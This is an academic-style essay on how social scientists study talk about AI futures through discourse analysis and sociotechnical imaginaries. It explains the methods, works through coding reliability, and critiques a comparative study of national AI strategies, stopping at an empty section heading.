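# Discourse and imaginary studies of AI futures talk: methods, findings, and what they show about the hazard

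## What the studies examine and what they can conclude

Social scientists study how people talk about the future of artificial intelligence. They collect policy papers, speeches and essays, and ask what future these texts describe and who gains authority from that description. Many work in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and society shape each other. Their two main tools are discourse analysis, the systematic study of how texts and talk give a subject its meaning, and the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, which is roughly a shared public vision of a good future that technology will help bring about.

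The studies examine texts by governments, AI company leaders and writers on existential risk. Governments publish national AI strategies that announce funds and rules and describe the society they hope AI will serve. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compares the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and calls such papers a hybrid of policy and discourse. Company leaders write for the general public about what AI will do for humanity. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) analyses two such essays from late 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Writers on existential risk argue in books, papers and open letters that advanced AI could pose a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

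Researchers usually justify studying talk about AI, rather than the machines themselves, with an old thesis from science and technology studies (STS) that money, law, politics and culture steer a technology's development, so it could have turned out otherwise. Richter (2026) applies this thesis to AI in *Negotiating the future of AI*, in a chapter first published in 2023 with Christian Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer. Governments and firms were then committing huge resources to something they described only vaguely, and whoever filled in the description had a chance to steer the spending. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that descriptions have effects, which has to be shown. It is also limited, because a society can choose how to build its boilers and who owns them, but can't choose physical facts such as the temperature at which water boils.

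### Discourse, and the critical kind of analysis

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used "discourse" to mean something closer to the rules of a discussion than the discussion itself. These rules determine, at a given time, which statements count as candidates for truth and who has the standing to make them. His interview *Truth and Power* gives the example of medicine, where doctors broke with their old propositions and ways of seeing and speaking within twenty-five or thirty years around the end of the eighteenth century. Foucault read this as a change in the rules by which a statement became scientifically acceptable. He used "régime of truth" to mean the kinds of discourse a society accepts as true, its procedures for sorting true from false, and the status of the people who do the sorting. He set aside the question of which statements are actually true, and wanted to see how "effects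 of truth" arise within discourses that are in themselves "neither true nor false". A Foucauldian discourse analysis of AI talk therefore examines what made it possible, in a given year and institution, for a minister to speak of superintelligent machines and be taken seriously.

Practitioners of critical discourse analysis (CDA), whose main schools Norman Fairclough and Ruth Wodak founded, link wording to social power and criticise what they find. Barkett, who follows Fairclough, examines what each essay includes and leaves out, how particular terms frame the subject, and how claims relate to the institutional position of the person making them. Grammar can also count as evidence. A CDA author will want to know why a writer chose "AI will transform office work", which mentions no employer, over "firms will use AI to replace clerks". The critic usually starts with a concern. Barkett's is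 that AI firms, unlike states, answer to no electorate for the futures they promote. Such a concern gives the work a purpose but also creates a constant risk of bias, since someone who sets out to find power at work in a text will rarely fail to find it.

### The sociotechnical imaginary

The term "sociotechnical imaginary" comes from the STS scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim. An early research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, already contains the central idea that an imaginary both describes a future people could attain and prescribes it as one they ought to attain. The founding study, Jasanoff and Kim's *Containing the Atom* (2009), compared nuclear power in two countries. In the United States, the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a "potentially runaway technology" that needed containment.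 In South Korea, the dominant vision was "atoms for development". According to the study, these visions underlay the two countries' very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

The 2009 definition fitted such cases closely. It spoke of "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that show themselves in a nation's own scientific and technological projects, and Richter notes that Jasanoff and Kim tied imaginaries to active exercises of state power, such as setting priorities and allocating funds. In 2015, in the volume *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Jasanoff redefined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Behind these visions stand shared ideas of a social order that advances in science and technology make attainable, and that supports such advances in turn. The nation has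 dropped out. As Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), in *Shaping the future*, point out in their review of 306 articles that use the concept, corporations, social movements and professional societies could now have imaginaries too. Without that change nobody could apply the term to OpenAI, or to a network of people worried about extinction. (Barkett quotes the 2015 wording but credits it to the 2009 paper, which hides the change.)

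The definition sets four conditions, and a vision can fail any of them. One is that the vision be "collectively held". According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, an individual's vision becomes an imaginary only when others adopt it and people start working to make it real. This leaves open how many people must share the vision, and which people. Bacchi, a policy scholar in Foucault's tradition, presses this point in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR* (2022) and worries that phrases like "the American sociotechnical imagination" hide dissent. Bacchi traces the notion of a single American political culture to the 1920s, when it helped to ease anxiety about strikes and riots. Defenders of the concept can reply, with Beck, Jasanoff and colleagues in *The governance of sociotechnical transformations to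 sustainability* (2021), that any complex society contains several imaginaries at once. The reply is fair as theory, but it does not help much with the evidence, because official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites, as the Harvard program's *Methodological Pointers* acknowledges. A national strategy shows what a government was willing to sign, but not whether its citizens, or even all its ministries, share the vision.

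An institution stabilises a vision by building it into budgets, agencies, laws and school curricula, which outlast speeches. This can happen, at least in part, without wider public support. Hendriks and colleagues cite research by Christiansen and Carton on "negative emissions" (technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air) in Sweden. Technical experts and some policymakers backed the vision, but it lacked resonance in society at large. Someone who read only the policy papers could easily have mistaken it for an imaginary.

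Public performance is the easiest condition to establish, since a published strategy or a keynote speech is itself a public performance. Barkett argues that a prediction from an anonymous blogger has no significance as an imaginary, but the same prediction from the head of the company building the system does. This is true, but it establishes only performance and institutional backing, not whether anyone else holds the vision. Bacchi is also right to distinguish performance from performativity, which is the capacity of a statement about the future to help bring that future about, for instance by drawing money and talent. A minister can present a vision publicly every year without having any such effect.

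The remaining term, "desirable", is hard to apply to extinction, because an imaginary is by definition a future that people want and existential risk is a future they dread. According to the thesis notes in Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, Jasanoff gave hope priority because efforts to build technological futures begin from positive visions of progress, with the fears attached to them. But Jasanoff's 2015 chapter, as quoted by the anthropology group CASTAC (2024), also uses a broader phrase, visions of desirable futures "(or of resistance against the undesirable)". Beck and colleagues likewise write of "desirable (or resisted)" futures.

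Researchers have used this latitude in different ways. Some pair the fear with a hope, as in the American nuclear case, where the runaway reactor is set against a future in which the state keeps it contained. Much existential-risk writing would fit that pattern, since it contrasts catastrophe with a flourishing world with safe AI. Others treat refusing a technology as the vision. Research described by the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society finds a stable "reverse" imaginary in Austria, whose people can picture the country as free of nuclear power and genetically modified food. A call to stop building advanced AI would fit this second pattern.

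Counting both hoped-for and dreaded futures as imaginaries works, but it means the word "desirable" no longer excludes much. The label can also mislead, because calling a warning an imaginary makes the danger sound like something the people giving it wish for or have made up. An engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse also has a desirable future in mind, one in which the bridge stands, but knowing this doesn't tell us whether the bridge is safe.

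Performativity can also work in opposite directions, since a promise that attracts money becomes more likely to come true, while a warning that people heed becomes less likely to. Richter allows for both, describing imaginaries as tied to resources that powerful actors use to "realize (or prevent)" a possible development.

### Vanguard visions and expectations

Much AI talk does not meet the four conditions, or does not meet them yet. Researchers often call such talk a "vanguard vision", Stephen Hilgartner's term for a vision of a technological future that a small group close to its development puts forward and that is not yet widely shared. Some vanguard visions become imaginaries, but Hendriks and colleagues stress that this is not guaranteed. "Vanguard vision" is probably the safer label for an essay by a chief executive, and Barkett uses both terms.

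The sociology of expectations, a neighbouring line of research, studies how particular promises about a technology attract attention, investment and allies. Its best-known claim, from Borup and colleagues in 2006, is that expectations are "generative", meaning that they guide activity and lend it legitimacy. Hendriks and colleagues use Industry 4.0, a programme for digital manufacturing in Germany, to distinguish expectations from imaginaries. The expectations were what industry associations told member firms they needed the programme for, which helped the firms justify particular investments. The imaginary was the broader vision of Germany's industrial future and social progress.

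Beck and colleagues argue that researchers on expectations mostly treat a vision as the explanation for change, whereas researchers on imaginaries ask how a society came to have the vision. This distinction is useful and easy to overlook. Explaining where a vision came from does not show that it had any effect, though Beck and colleagues also write that imaginaries "bring material projects into being".

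### Four kinds of conclusion

A study may conclude that a country's strategy presents AI as inevitable, as Bareis and Katzenbach roughly do for all four countries they examine. Readers can easily move from this to a much stronger conclusion, so it helps to give each kind of conclusion its own name.

| Kind of conclusion | What it concerns | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Text claim | The content and wording of a text | The strategy presents AI as inevitable. |
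| Effect claim | What a text does to readers, budgets, laws or research | Because of that presentation, parliament funded AI with little debate. |
| Motive claim | Why the speakers say what they say | Ministers chose that presentation to avoid a debate. |
| Hazard claim | Whether AI is in fact dangerous, and how likely the harm is | AI is unlikely to cause the harms that ministers treat as unavoidable. |

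Researchers who claim that a set of texts presents AI as inevitable need quotations, a fair selection of documents and some rule for what counts as "inevitable". In its 2017 plan, which Bareis and Katzenbach analyse, the Chinese government wrote that the rapid development of AI "will profoundly change human society and life and change the world". This is clearly a forecast of a large change, but whether it also presents the change as unavoidable is a matter of interpretation. A careful researcher will look for passages that suggest otherwise, such as conditions or options to slow down.

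To show that a document's rhetoric had an effect, a researcher needs evidence from outside the document, such as whether legislators read it, whether they cited it when they voted, and whether countries with similar resources but more restrained language spent less. National strategies are hard to test this way because governments may announce the funding in the same paper as the rhetoric, and both may follow from a decision the cabinet made months earlier. In that case, the rhetoric did not cause the spending. Barkett acknowledges that critical discourse analysis can identify the rhetorical operations in a text but does not establish how audiences receive them.

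Motives are even harder to establish, because the same sentence can express a sincere belief or serve as a sales pitch. Barkett grants that a sceptic might read the two company essays as rational signals to the market, in which talk of inevitability supports the firm's valuation and humanitarian language manages the risk of regulation. To establish that, a researcher would want drafts, internal memos, interviews, or occasions when the speakers' interests conflicted with their stated views. A strict Foucauldian should not make claims about motives at all, because Foucault wanted an analysis that could "get rid of the subject itself". An author who adopts his method and then concludes with what the ministers really wanted has changed methods without acknowledging it.

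Assessing the hazard claim requires evidence about what AI systems can do, how they behave in tests, what has already gone wrong, how well the safeguards hold, and whether the arguments for future danger are sound. Close reading of a strategy cannot supply this evidence, although the strategy may cite some of it. Foucault analysed the authority of atomic scientists while taking the bomb to be real. In *Truth and Power*, he attributed their authority to speak on behalf of everyone partly to the fact that the nuclear threat affected the whole human race.

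The four kinds of claim often appear together in one sentence, and sometimes in one word. Writing that a phrase "serves to" deflect regulation makes an effect claim and suggests a motive. The word "hype" is a harder case because using it requires a view of what AI can really do. Bareis and Katzenbach rely on such a view when they report from earlier research that the industry's influence on news coverage favours an "overhyped" vision of AI. That view may have been right in 2021, but it came from outside the coverage, and it needs checking again as the systems change.

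## How a study is carried out, step by step

### The question

Before opening any text, a researcher has to decide what to find out. A question about content, such as which dangers a set of speeches describes and whom the speakers hold responsible, leads to claims about the texts and requires only the speeches. A question about change requires speeches from several dates. A question about consequences also requires outside evidence, which the researcher has to plan for now because it is usually too late to collect it when writing up.

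The wording of a research question can also decide the answer in advance. A question needs rewriting if the researcher can't describe a result that would count as a "no". Molina Avila (2025), in *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, asked to what extent OpenAI's public talk about risk obscures "current real harms by emphasizing future existential threats". "To what extent" allows the answer "not at all", but "obscures" already describes an effect on an audience, and calling only the current harms "real" ranks them above future threats before the analysis starts. A safer question would have been how much space OpenAI gives to each and what response it proposes. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, set out to study how three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", although they then asked of each text whether AI's development appears inevitable at all.

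### The choice of approach

Four procedures are in common use. They overlap, and many authors borrow from more than one.

Norman Fairclough's three-dimensional model suits a researcher who has a few texts and wants to connect their grammar to institutions. Fairclough (1993), in *Critical discourse analysis and the marketization of public discourse*, treats any use of language as at once a text, an instance of discursive practice (people producing, distributing and consuming the text) and a piece of social practice. For the text, the analyst examines vocabulary, the links between sentences and the grammar of the clause, including who acts on whom and how strongly the writer commits to each claim. For discursive practice, the analyst asks who produced the text, which existing genres and ways of speaking they combined, and how readers interpret it. For social practice, the analyst relates both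 to power relations in the immediate situation, the institution and the wider society. Fairclough applied the model to British universities, whose public language was becoming more like that of the market.

The middle dimension, how a text is produced and read, connects the other two. Producers leave "traces" in a text and readers interpret it from "cues", so a claim about how wording relates to power has to account for both groups. Researchers in a hurry tend to skip this step, going from a noun with no agent to a conclusion about late capitalism without checking who drafted the sentence or who read it.

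Ruth Wodak's discourse-historical approach puts more weight on background. Wodak designed it in the 1990s to analyse implicit discrimination, where a phrase may look innocent to anyone who does not know its earlier uses. In Molina Avila's account, the analyst identifies a text's topics, then its discursive strategies, then the wording that carries them out. Five questions guide the work, each matched to a strategy: how the author names people, things and events (nomination), what qualities the author gives them (predication), what arguments the author uses (argumentation), whose perspective the author takes (perspectivisation), and whether the author speaks openly, intensifies the point or tones it down (intensification or mitigation). The approach defines a strategy as "a more or less intentional plan", so an analyst who has just listed five strategies can easily end up claiming a motive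 without any evidence about intentions.

Foucault left little explicit procedure, so Foucauldian analysts usually follow one written by someone else. In Jäger and Maier's *Analysing discourses and dispositives* (2014), the analyst first chooses a topic and a social location, such as immigration in newspapers. For the structural analysis, the analyst lists every relevant article, sorts the subtopics into groups, counts them, notes which are conspicuously missing, and checks how they cluster around events. The analyst then reads typical articles in detail and combines the two sets of results to map what people in that place can say and the limits on it. Rhetorical detours help identify those limits. A speaker who begins "I am not racist, but" reveals a limit by trying to get around it, and a politician who declares that there is no alternative is trying to narrow what others may propose. The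 approach suits questions about how a topic became respectable, but is a poor choice for studying a single document.

An imaginaries analysis has no standard procedure. Oldenburg and Papyshev turned the concept into a grid of questions about the future society a text describes, the social order and values it favours, the role of science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice. The grid is quick to use and makes texts easy to compare, but almost any text about the future will yield answers, even if nobody else shares its vision and no institution has adopted it. A slower method is to follow a vision through time. The British Society for Literature and Science (2017), reviewing *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, reports that Jasanoff suggests four phases: origins among elite groups, embedding in tangible things and cultural goods, resistance, and extension. The Harvard Program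 on Science, Technology and Society recommends combining documents with interviews, observation, images and the study of controversies. It also recommends comparing countries, because people rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares. Following this advice lets a researcher test whether a vision is collectively held, but it takes years, which is probably why so many papers about AI use the grid or something like it.

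### The corpus

Choosing the corpus probably affects the result more than any later step. A researcher can take every text inside some boundary, such as all national strategies published before a certain date. This prevents favouritism but may produce more material than anyone can read closely. A researcher can also search a database by keyword, which others can repeat but which returns many irrelevant texts. Or they can choose a few rich texts by judgement, which allows close reading but depends heavily on that judgement being fair.

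Whatever the method, the rule for selecting texts should be explicit enough for a stranger to apply. For their review of research on imaginaries, for example, Hendriks and colleagues began with 1,823 publications that cited the founding works, cut these to 612 by language, publication type and the terms in the title, abstract or keywords, and then kept the 306 that actually used or developed the concept. The first two authors discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. A pilot also helps. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, ran one before studying British press coverage of AI as an existential risk, and found that a single event can dominate headlines for months and that articles containing the right keywords often mention the topic only in passing. Horváthová then lengthened the period and revised the keywords. Even a carefully chosen end date can exclude relevant coverage.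 Horváthová's period ended on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, so the corpus could include at most the first day's coverage of it.

Researchers in this tradition often stop collecting texts at saturation, the point where new texts add no new arguments. Jäger and Maier observe that this comes sooner than statisticians expect, since the range of what people say on a topic in one place and time is "amazingly limited". Saturation supports a claim about the range of arguments but not about their proportions, because the researcher stopped collecting once new arguments stopped appearing.

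The worst sampling fault is to pick texts because they show the pattern being studied. Molina Avila found two interviews with OpenAI executives by searching YouTube for "OpenAI on risks", and kept only the parts of a Senate hearing that fitted the research theme. Molina Avila defends this as purposeful sampling, which looks for cases rich in information. That defence holds for studying how OpenAI's leaders talk about risk once the subject comes up, but not for claims about how much of the company's talk concerns risk, because the search and the trimming left out talk about other subjects.

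A related fault is the lack of contrast texts. Suppose a researcher finds that AI companies describe their product as both promising and dangerous. Drug companies may do the same. Without some texts from another industry, an earlier period or a rival group, the researcher can't tell whether the finding is specific to AI or applies to companies with risky products in general. Contrast texts take little effort to collect, but surprisingly few studies include them.

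Oldenburg and Papyshev examine one manifesto-style text for each of their three groups, and they use the investor Marc Andreessen's to represent all accelerationists, people who want AI development to go faster. They explain that formal organisations are less common in that camp, and they call the result a snapshot. The explanation is reasonable, but the text is still mainly evidence of Andreessen's own views. To extend the conclusions to the whole group, a researcher would need to show that other accelerationists share his views, or at least that they cite the manifesto with approval.

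Mixing genres causes a less obvious problem, because speakers have more control in some genres than in others. Senators choose the topics in a hearing, and a journalist chooses them in an interview, where an editor may also cut the answers afterwards. On a company website, nobody interrupts. A speaker who sounds alarmed before the Senate and cheerful on the website may be adapting to two occasions rather than holding two positions. Using several genres can strengthen a study if the same pattern turns up in each, but readers can see that only if the researcher reports them separately.

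### Reading and coding

In close reading, the analyst works through a passage line by line and argues for an interpretation, with quotations as evidence. This lets the analyst pick up irony, presupposition and things left unsaid. In coded reading, the analyst divides the corpus into passages and labels each one with a code according to a written rule. Coding loses nuance but allows counting, and it forces the analyst to look at dull passages as well as striking ones. The analyst may take the codes from theory before reading starts or develop them from the texts. Codes taken from theory make studies comparable. Codes developed from the texts are less likely to force the material into the analyst's expectations, although those expectations also influence which codes emerge.

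The two kinds of reading work well together. *The Institutionalization of Hatred Politics in the Mediterranean*, which examines online news during the European refugee crisis, starts with word frequencies and keywords across the corpus, then looks at the words around the most important terms, and only then reads extracts closely as examples of the main patterns. Jäger and Maier likewise choose articles for close reading only after the structural analysis has established what is typical. Both procedures give readers some assurance that the quoted passages are representative.

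A close reading in which every quotation fits has probably been tidied, because real texts contain hedges, contradictions and leftovers from earlier drafts. Jäger and Maier remark that interpretations of single features usually fit together "like the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle". They may be right, but an analyst who expects this will be inclined to distort the evidence to make it fit. Coding more often fails because a category is too wide. Horváthová counts talk of autonomous weapons as existential-risk discourse, along with talk of extinction. This is legitimate if readers know about it, but the count would include articles about armed drones written without any thought of extinction.

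### Interpretation: one sentence read four ways

The approaches differ most in what they lead an analyst to notice, which is easy to see with a very short text. The readings below illustrate this and are not published findings.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with a long list of signatories. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

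An analyst who follows Fairclough would start with the grammar. The subject of the sentence is an activity, "mitigating", but the sentence doesn't name who should do it. The danger comes "from AI", with no mention of the companies that build AI, though several of their chief executives signed the sentence. "The risk" presupposes that a risk exists, and "other" groups it with risks that readers already take seriously. But the main verb is "should be" rather than "will be", the sentence gives no date or probability, and "mitigating" implies that people can reduce the risk. A researcher who codes existential-risk writing as fatalistic would have to count this sentence as an exception.

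At the level of discursive practice, the analyst looks at what happened to the sentence afterwards. The signatories endorsed a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which does not make the dangers equal. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune (2023) reported threats to human survival "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". Within a day, a stronger claim than the signed one was circulating, and the organisers' own headline was one source of it. The analyst would have to ask Fortune's journalist whether the comparison came from that headline. At the level of social practice, the analyst would consider what company leaders gain by warning about their own product, which can't be determined from the sentence itself.

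Wodak's five questions make the argument clearer. The statement calls the threat "AI", although the preamble speaks of "advanced AI". The predicate "societal-scale" presents the threat as large. There is no "we", so the authority has to come from the list of names below. "Extinction" and "global" intensify the claim, while "risk" softens it. The argument is an analogy: governments treat pandemics and nuclear war as global priorities, the risk of extinction from AI belongs with them, so governments should treat it the same way. The whole argument depends on the second premise, which the sentence does nothing to support. History helps explain why the analogy might persuade readers in 2023. In the press release, the Center for AI Safety recalled Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19.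 Wodak's questions can expose the unsupported premise but cannot test it.

A Foucauldian would find the preamble more interesting than the sentence. The Center for AI Safety wrote there that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. The Center was describing almost exactly what a Foucauldian means by a limit on what people can say, and was trying to move that limit. A release-day post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expresses the hope of bringing the risk "further into the overton window", meaning the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. The organisers also distributed authority by sorting the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the first group and Sam Altman of OpenAI in the second. This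 reading has severe limits, however. Jäger and Maier hold that the effects of a single text are "almost impossible to prove", so a Foucauldian would need many texts from before and after May 2023 to show that the boundary moved, and further evidence to show that the statement helped move it.

The imaginaries grid gives the thinnest result. The sentence says only that humanity survives in the desired future. "Global priority" suggests cooperation between states but names no institution. AI appears as a source of danger that human beings can do something about. The statement is a public performance, but a signature on one sentence is weak evidence of a collectively held vision. The signatories include Altman and the climate writer Bill McKibben, who would probably describe different good societies. The organisers may have kept the sentence short for that reason. An analyst who fills in the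 missing vision from Altman's essays and attributes it to every signatory repeats the mistake of treating one author as a movement.

All four readings would be identical whether the true chance of extinction were one in ten or one in a million. An analyst who wants to judge whether the signatories' assertions are true or sincere, for instance by using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's list of validity claims, needs evidence that none of these procedures collects.

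An interpretation is unreliable if nothing in the text could count against it. Suppose an analyst concludes that the statement distracts people from harms that AI already causes. The statement doesn't mention those harms, which fits this reading. But in the accompanying press release, the Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to address the negative impacts that people around the world already feel. The analyst might reply that this passage was included only for appearances. Both omitting present harms and discussing them would then count as support for the distraction reading, so the analyst would no longer be testing it against the text.

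### Checks

Some checks take very little effort. The analyst can go back through the corpus looking only for passages that contradict the main finding, and publish the strongest of them. The analyst can also state their own political position, as Horváthová does in acknowledging left-wing politics and scepticism about corporate power. Readers then know which way any bias is likely to lean. Stating a position does not remove the bias, though, and an author who has done so may be tempted to consider the matter closed.

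Coded readings can be checked numerically. Two people independently apply the same rule to the same passages, then compare their results. Suppose the code is "inevitability", and the rule is to mark a passage if its author presents some development in AI as certain to happen whatever anyone decides. Out of 100 passages, coder A marks 40 and coder B marks 30, including 25 that A also marked.

| | B marks | B does not mark | Total |
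|---|---|---|---|
| A marks | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| A does not mark | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders agree on 25 + 55 = 80 passages, so raw agreement is 0.80. That sounds good, but some of it would occur even if both had marked passages at random. With A marking 40 per cent and B 30 per cent, chance alone would have them both mark 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 of the passages and both pass over 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, which makes 0.54 in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

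kappa = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

The correction matters most for rare codes. If each coder had marked only ten passages, with no overlap, raw agreement would still be 0.80 because both had left the same 80 passages unmarked. Kappa would be about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

By a common rule of thumb, a kappa of 0.57 is moderate agreement. That is enough to say that two people can recognise what the written rule describes, and that inevitability occurs in roughly a third of the passages. It is not enough for much confidence about any particular passage, since both coders marked only 25 of the 45 passages that at least one of them marked. If A had coded one year and B the other, the researcher could not report a rise from 30 to 40 per cent between the two years, because the coders differ by that much on identical material. With only 100 passages, the kappa is also uncertain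 by about 0.17 in either direction. The sensible next step is to look at the 20 disagreements. A alone marked 15 of these passages and B alone marked five, so A is probably applying the rule more loosely, perhaps by counting every "AI will transform". The coders can then clarify the rule and test it on new passages.

Even a perfect kappa would show only that the coders apply the rule the same way. If the rule is a bad test of inevitability, or if both coders learned the same mistake in training, they will agree on the wrong answer.

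Interpretivists, who hold that understanding a text always involves the reader's own standpoint, object to measuring agreement between coders. They argue that agreement statistics suit questions with a short list of possible answers. The extinction statement doesn't mention companies, for example, but nobody computes a kappa for what that omission means, and two scholars who interpret it differently may both have noticed something real. Training coders until they agree can also remove the differences worth studying, such as when engineers and trade unionists understand "AI will transform work" in different ways. Jäger and Maier take a middle position. They suggest that several researchers rate how typical each article is, so that the selection is plausible to more than one person, and they want procedures that are "systematic and transparent, but not mechanical".

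The objection is sound for interpretations, which other readers have to judge by the quotations and the argument. It does not apply to claims about quantity, which interpretive authors often make in their conclusions with words such as "mostly", "dominant" and "increasingly". Those claims need a count and some evidence that a second person would have counted in roughly the same way.

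## What studies of national AI strategies found

Most observers regard Canada's 2017 strategy as the first national AI strategy. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published one, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). Researchers on imaginaries took an early interest in these strategies because a government can back its description of the future with a budget and laws.

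### One story in four countries

Bareis and Katzenbach studied how the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany turned vague talk about AI into what looked like a settled path. They read 14 documents closely, at first without regard to country, and grouped the recurring themes into four building blocks: the inevitability of AI, its necessity, uncertainty about the outcome, and leadership. They then worked out how the blocks formed a single story. They were more interested in the structure of the argument than in policy measures.

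Some leaders describe AI as a break with the past, and others as the next in a line of national achievements. The report of a 2018 White House summit contains both versions. It quotes Donald Trump saying that Americans were "on the verge of new technological revolutions", and the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios recalling that American oil had "fueled world industries". Bareis and Katzenbach argue that both versions make AI look like a force that sweeps over society and that people can only adapt to.

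Governments then cite competition to argue that AI is necessary. The Pentagon warned that failing to adopt it would produce "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", weaker alliances and a lower standard of living. The German government wrote that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". By this reasoning, no responsible leader can decline AI, because the country's economy, security and social order all depend on it.

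At this point the tone changes, and governments describe the future as open again. The Chinese government hoped that AI would help with an ageing population and environmental limits, and called for strong leadership in "a spirit of hammering nails". Emmanuel Macron promised to build "the true renaissance that Europe needs".

If AI is an overwhelming historical force, it is hard to see what is left for leaders to decide. Bareis and Katzenbach call the strategies' turn to leadership "a somewhat inconsistent departure". They explain it by arguing that uncertainty is useful to politicians because it gives them a reason to step in and ask for commitment. This goes beyond a text claim to an effect claim about what the rhetoric achieves, and it comes close to a motive claim.

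A less suspicious explanation is that a government may believe both that AI will advance around the world whatever it does and that its own laws will decide who benefits at home. These beliefs are consistent, and for France and Germany in 2018 they were reasonable. This defence is weaker for the United States and China, since their own companies and agencies were producing much of the progress that their leaders described as coming.

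The evidence for inevitability is also weaker than the evidence for competition. Trump said the new revolutions "could" improve life. Macron said the revolution was happening today, but in the same passage he also said "we have to choose". The Pentagon warned about failure to adopt AI, which is only possible if AI is hardly inevitable, even if it is necessary for success. Germany does not appear among the quotations about historical rupture and legacy, and the German sentence about the fast and the slow concerns digitalisation in general. It is also unclear what would have counted against the finding, because Bareis and Katzenbach treat a text in which AI has no precedent and a text full of precedents as support for the same conclusion.

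### Four visions of society

The visions that follow from this common story differ widely. Germany's vision focuses on manufacturing, under the brand "AI made in Germany", and on an ethical promise of "freedom of action and self-determination for each and every citizen". France's humanist vision applies AI to the early detection of disease, regions with too few doctors and zero-emission transport. Macron also warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control.

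In the American documents, the government said that AI would "empower the American worker" and that private industry would lead, with the government removing barriers "wherever and whenever we can". Bareis and Katzenbach read this as a patriotism that equates the nation's technical progress with its social progress. The Chinese government also promised better living standards, but it wanted AI systems to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and help in "effectively maintaining social stability". Bareis and Katzenbach call this vision a cybernetic control system, meaning one that constantly monitors citizens and adjusts their behaviour.

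These are claims about the texts, and the quotations support them fairly well. Bareis and Katzenbach add that the visions reflect the countries' "vast cultural, political, and economic differences". A comparison of four countries is a weak test of this explanation, because the countries differ in so many ways at once.

### The lock-in thesis

Bareis and Katzenbach's most ambitious argument is that the visions in these strategies "start to materialize in projects, infrastructures, and organizations" as governments fund AI research, adopt principles and pass laws. Each step makes the next one in the same direction easier and a change of course harder, and this path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road". Politicians also become trapped by their own promises, because they lose face if the AI future they promised does not arrive. Drawing on Harro van Lente and Arie Rip's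 work in the sociology of expectations, Bareis and Katzenbach describe how an option becomes a promise, then a requirement, and finally something that technologists must work on and others must support.

They hedge this thesis in the body of the paper, where they expect resistance, patent disputes and falling governments, and call the route from talk to technology "anything but a linear progression". The abstract says more firmly that the visions "yield a performative lock-in function". In the conclusion, they write that closure already seems to be under way.

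These are all claims about effects, and testing them would require budgets and laws from later years. Bareis and Katzenbach also give a reason to doubt them. They write in the methods section that strategies are open to "radical dismissals and reorientations", and mention the change of course in the United States after the 2016 election. If a new president can discard a strategy that easily, the lock-in must come from something other than the text, perhaps data centres or researchers' careers.

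Bareis and Katzenbach also make claims about motive, though they interviewed no ministers. They call the comparison of AI with past revolutions "a strategic move" to foster celebration of technology. That may be right, but a speechwriter who compares AI with the railway may simply think the comparison is apt.

### The documents behind the result

Bareis and Katzenbach included any document that one of the four governments officially labelled an AI strategy between 2016 and 2020, if it contained some policy measures. They made an exception for one American text from 2021, after Joe Biden took office. The 14 documents are of very different kinds, and Bareis and Katzenbach quote from only nine of them.

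| Country | Documents | Passages quoted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report of a White House summit; summaries of the Pentagon's AI strategy and of the National Defense Strategy; an executive order; a text on a research task force | 10, of which 7 from the summit report |
| Germany | AI strategy; High-Tech Strategy 2025; comments on a European Union white paper | 3 |
| France | Report by an expert group (the Villani report); speech by Macron; web page | 5, of which 3 from the speech |
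| China | Development plan of 2017; three-year action plan; white paper on technical standards | 8, all from the development plan |

The mixture matters because a speaker at a summit has much more reason to sound grand than someone writing a white paper on technical standards. If the analysts had compared the summit report with the Chinese standards paper, they might have found a cautious China and a visionary America. The French, German and Chinese lists also include nothing like the two Pentagon documents, so military rivalry was likely to be more prominent in the American material from the start.

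Four of the five American texts date from Trump's first term. The Obama administration's plan for AI research, published in October 2016, falls within the stated period but is not included. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the Biden administration twice to show that talk of leadership continued, but two sentences from one text on research infrastructure are weak evidence of that. The American vision they describe is mainly that of one administration, and largely of one event. Their finding of a common story is better supported, because the story recurs in four languages and several genres.

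### Feelings in 22 European strategies

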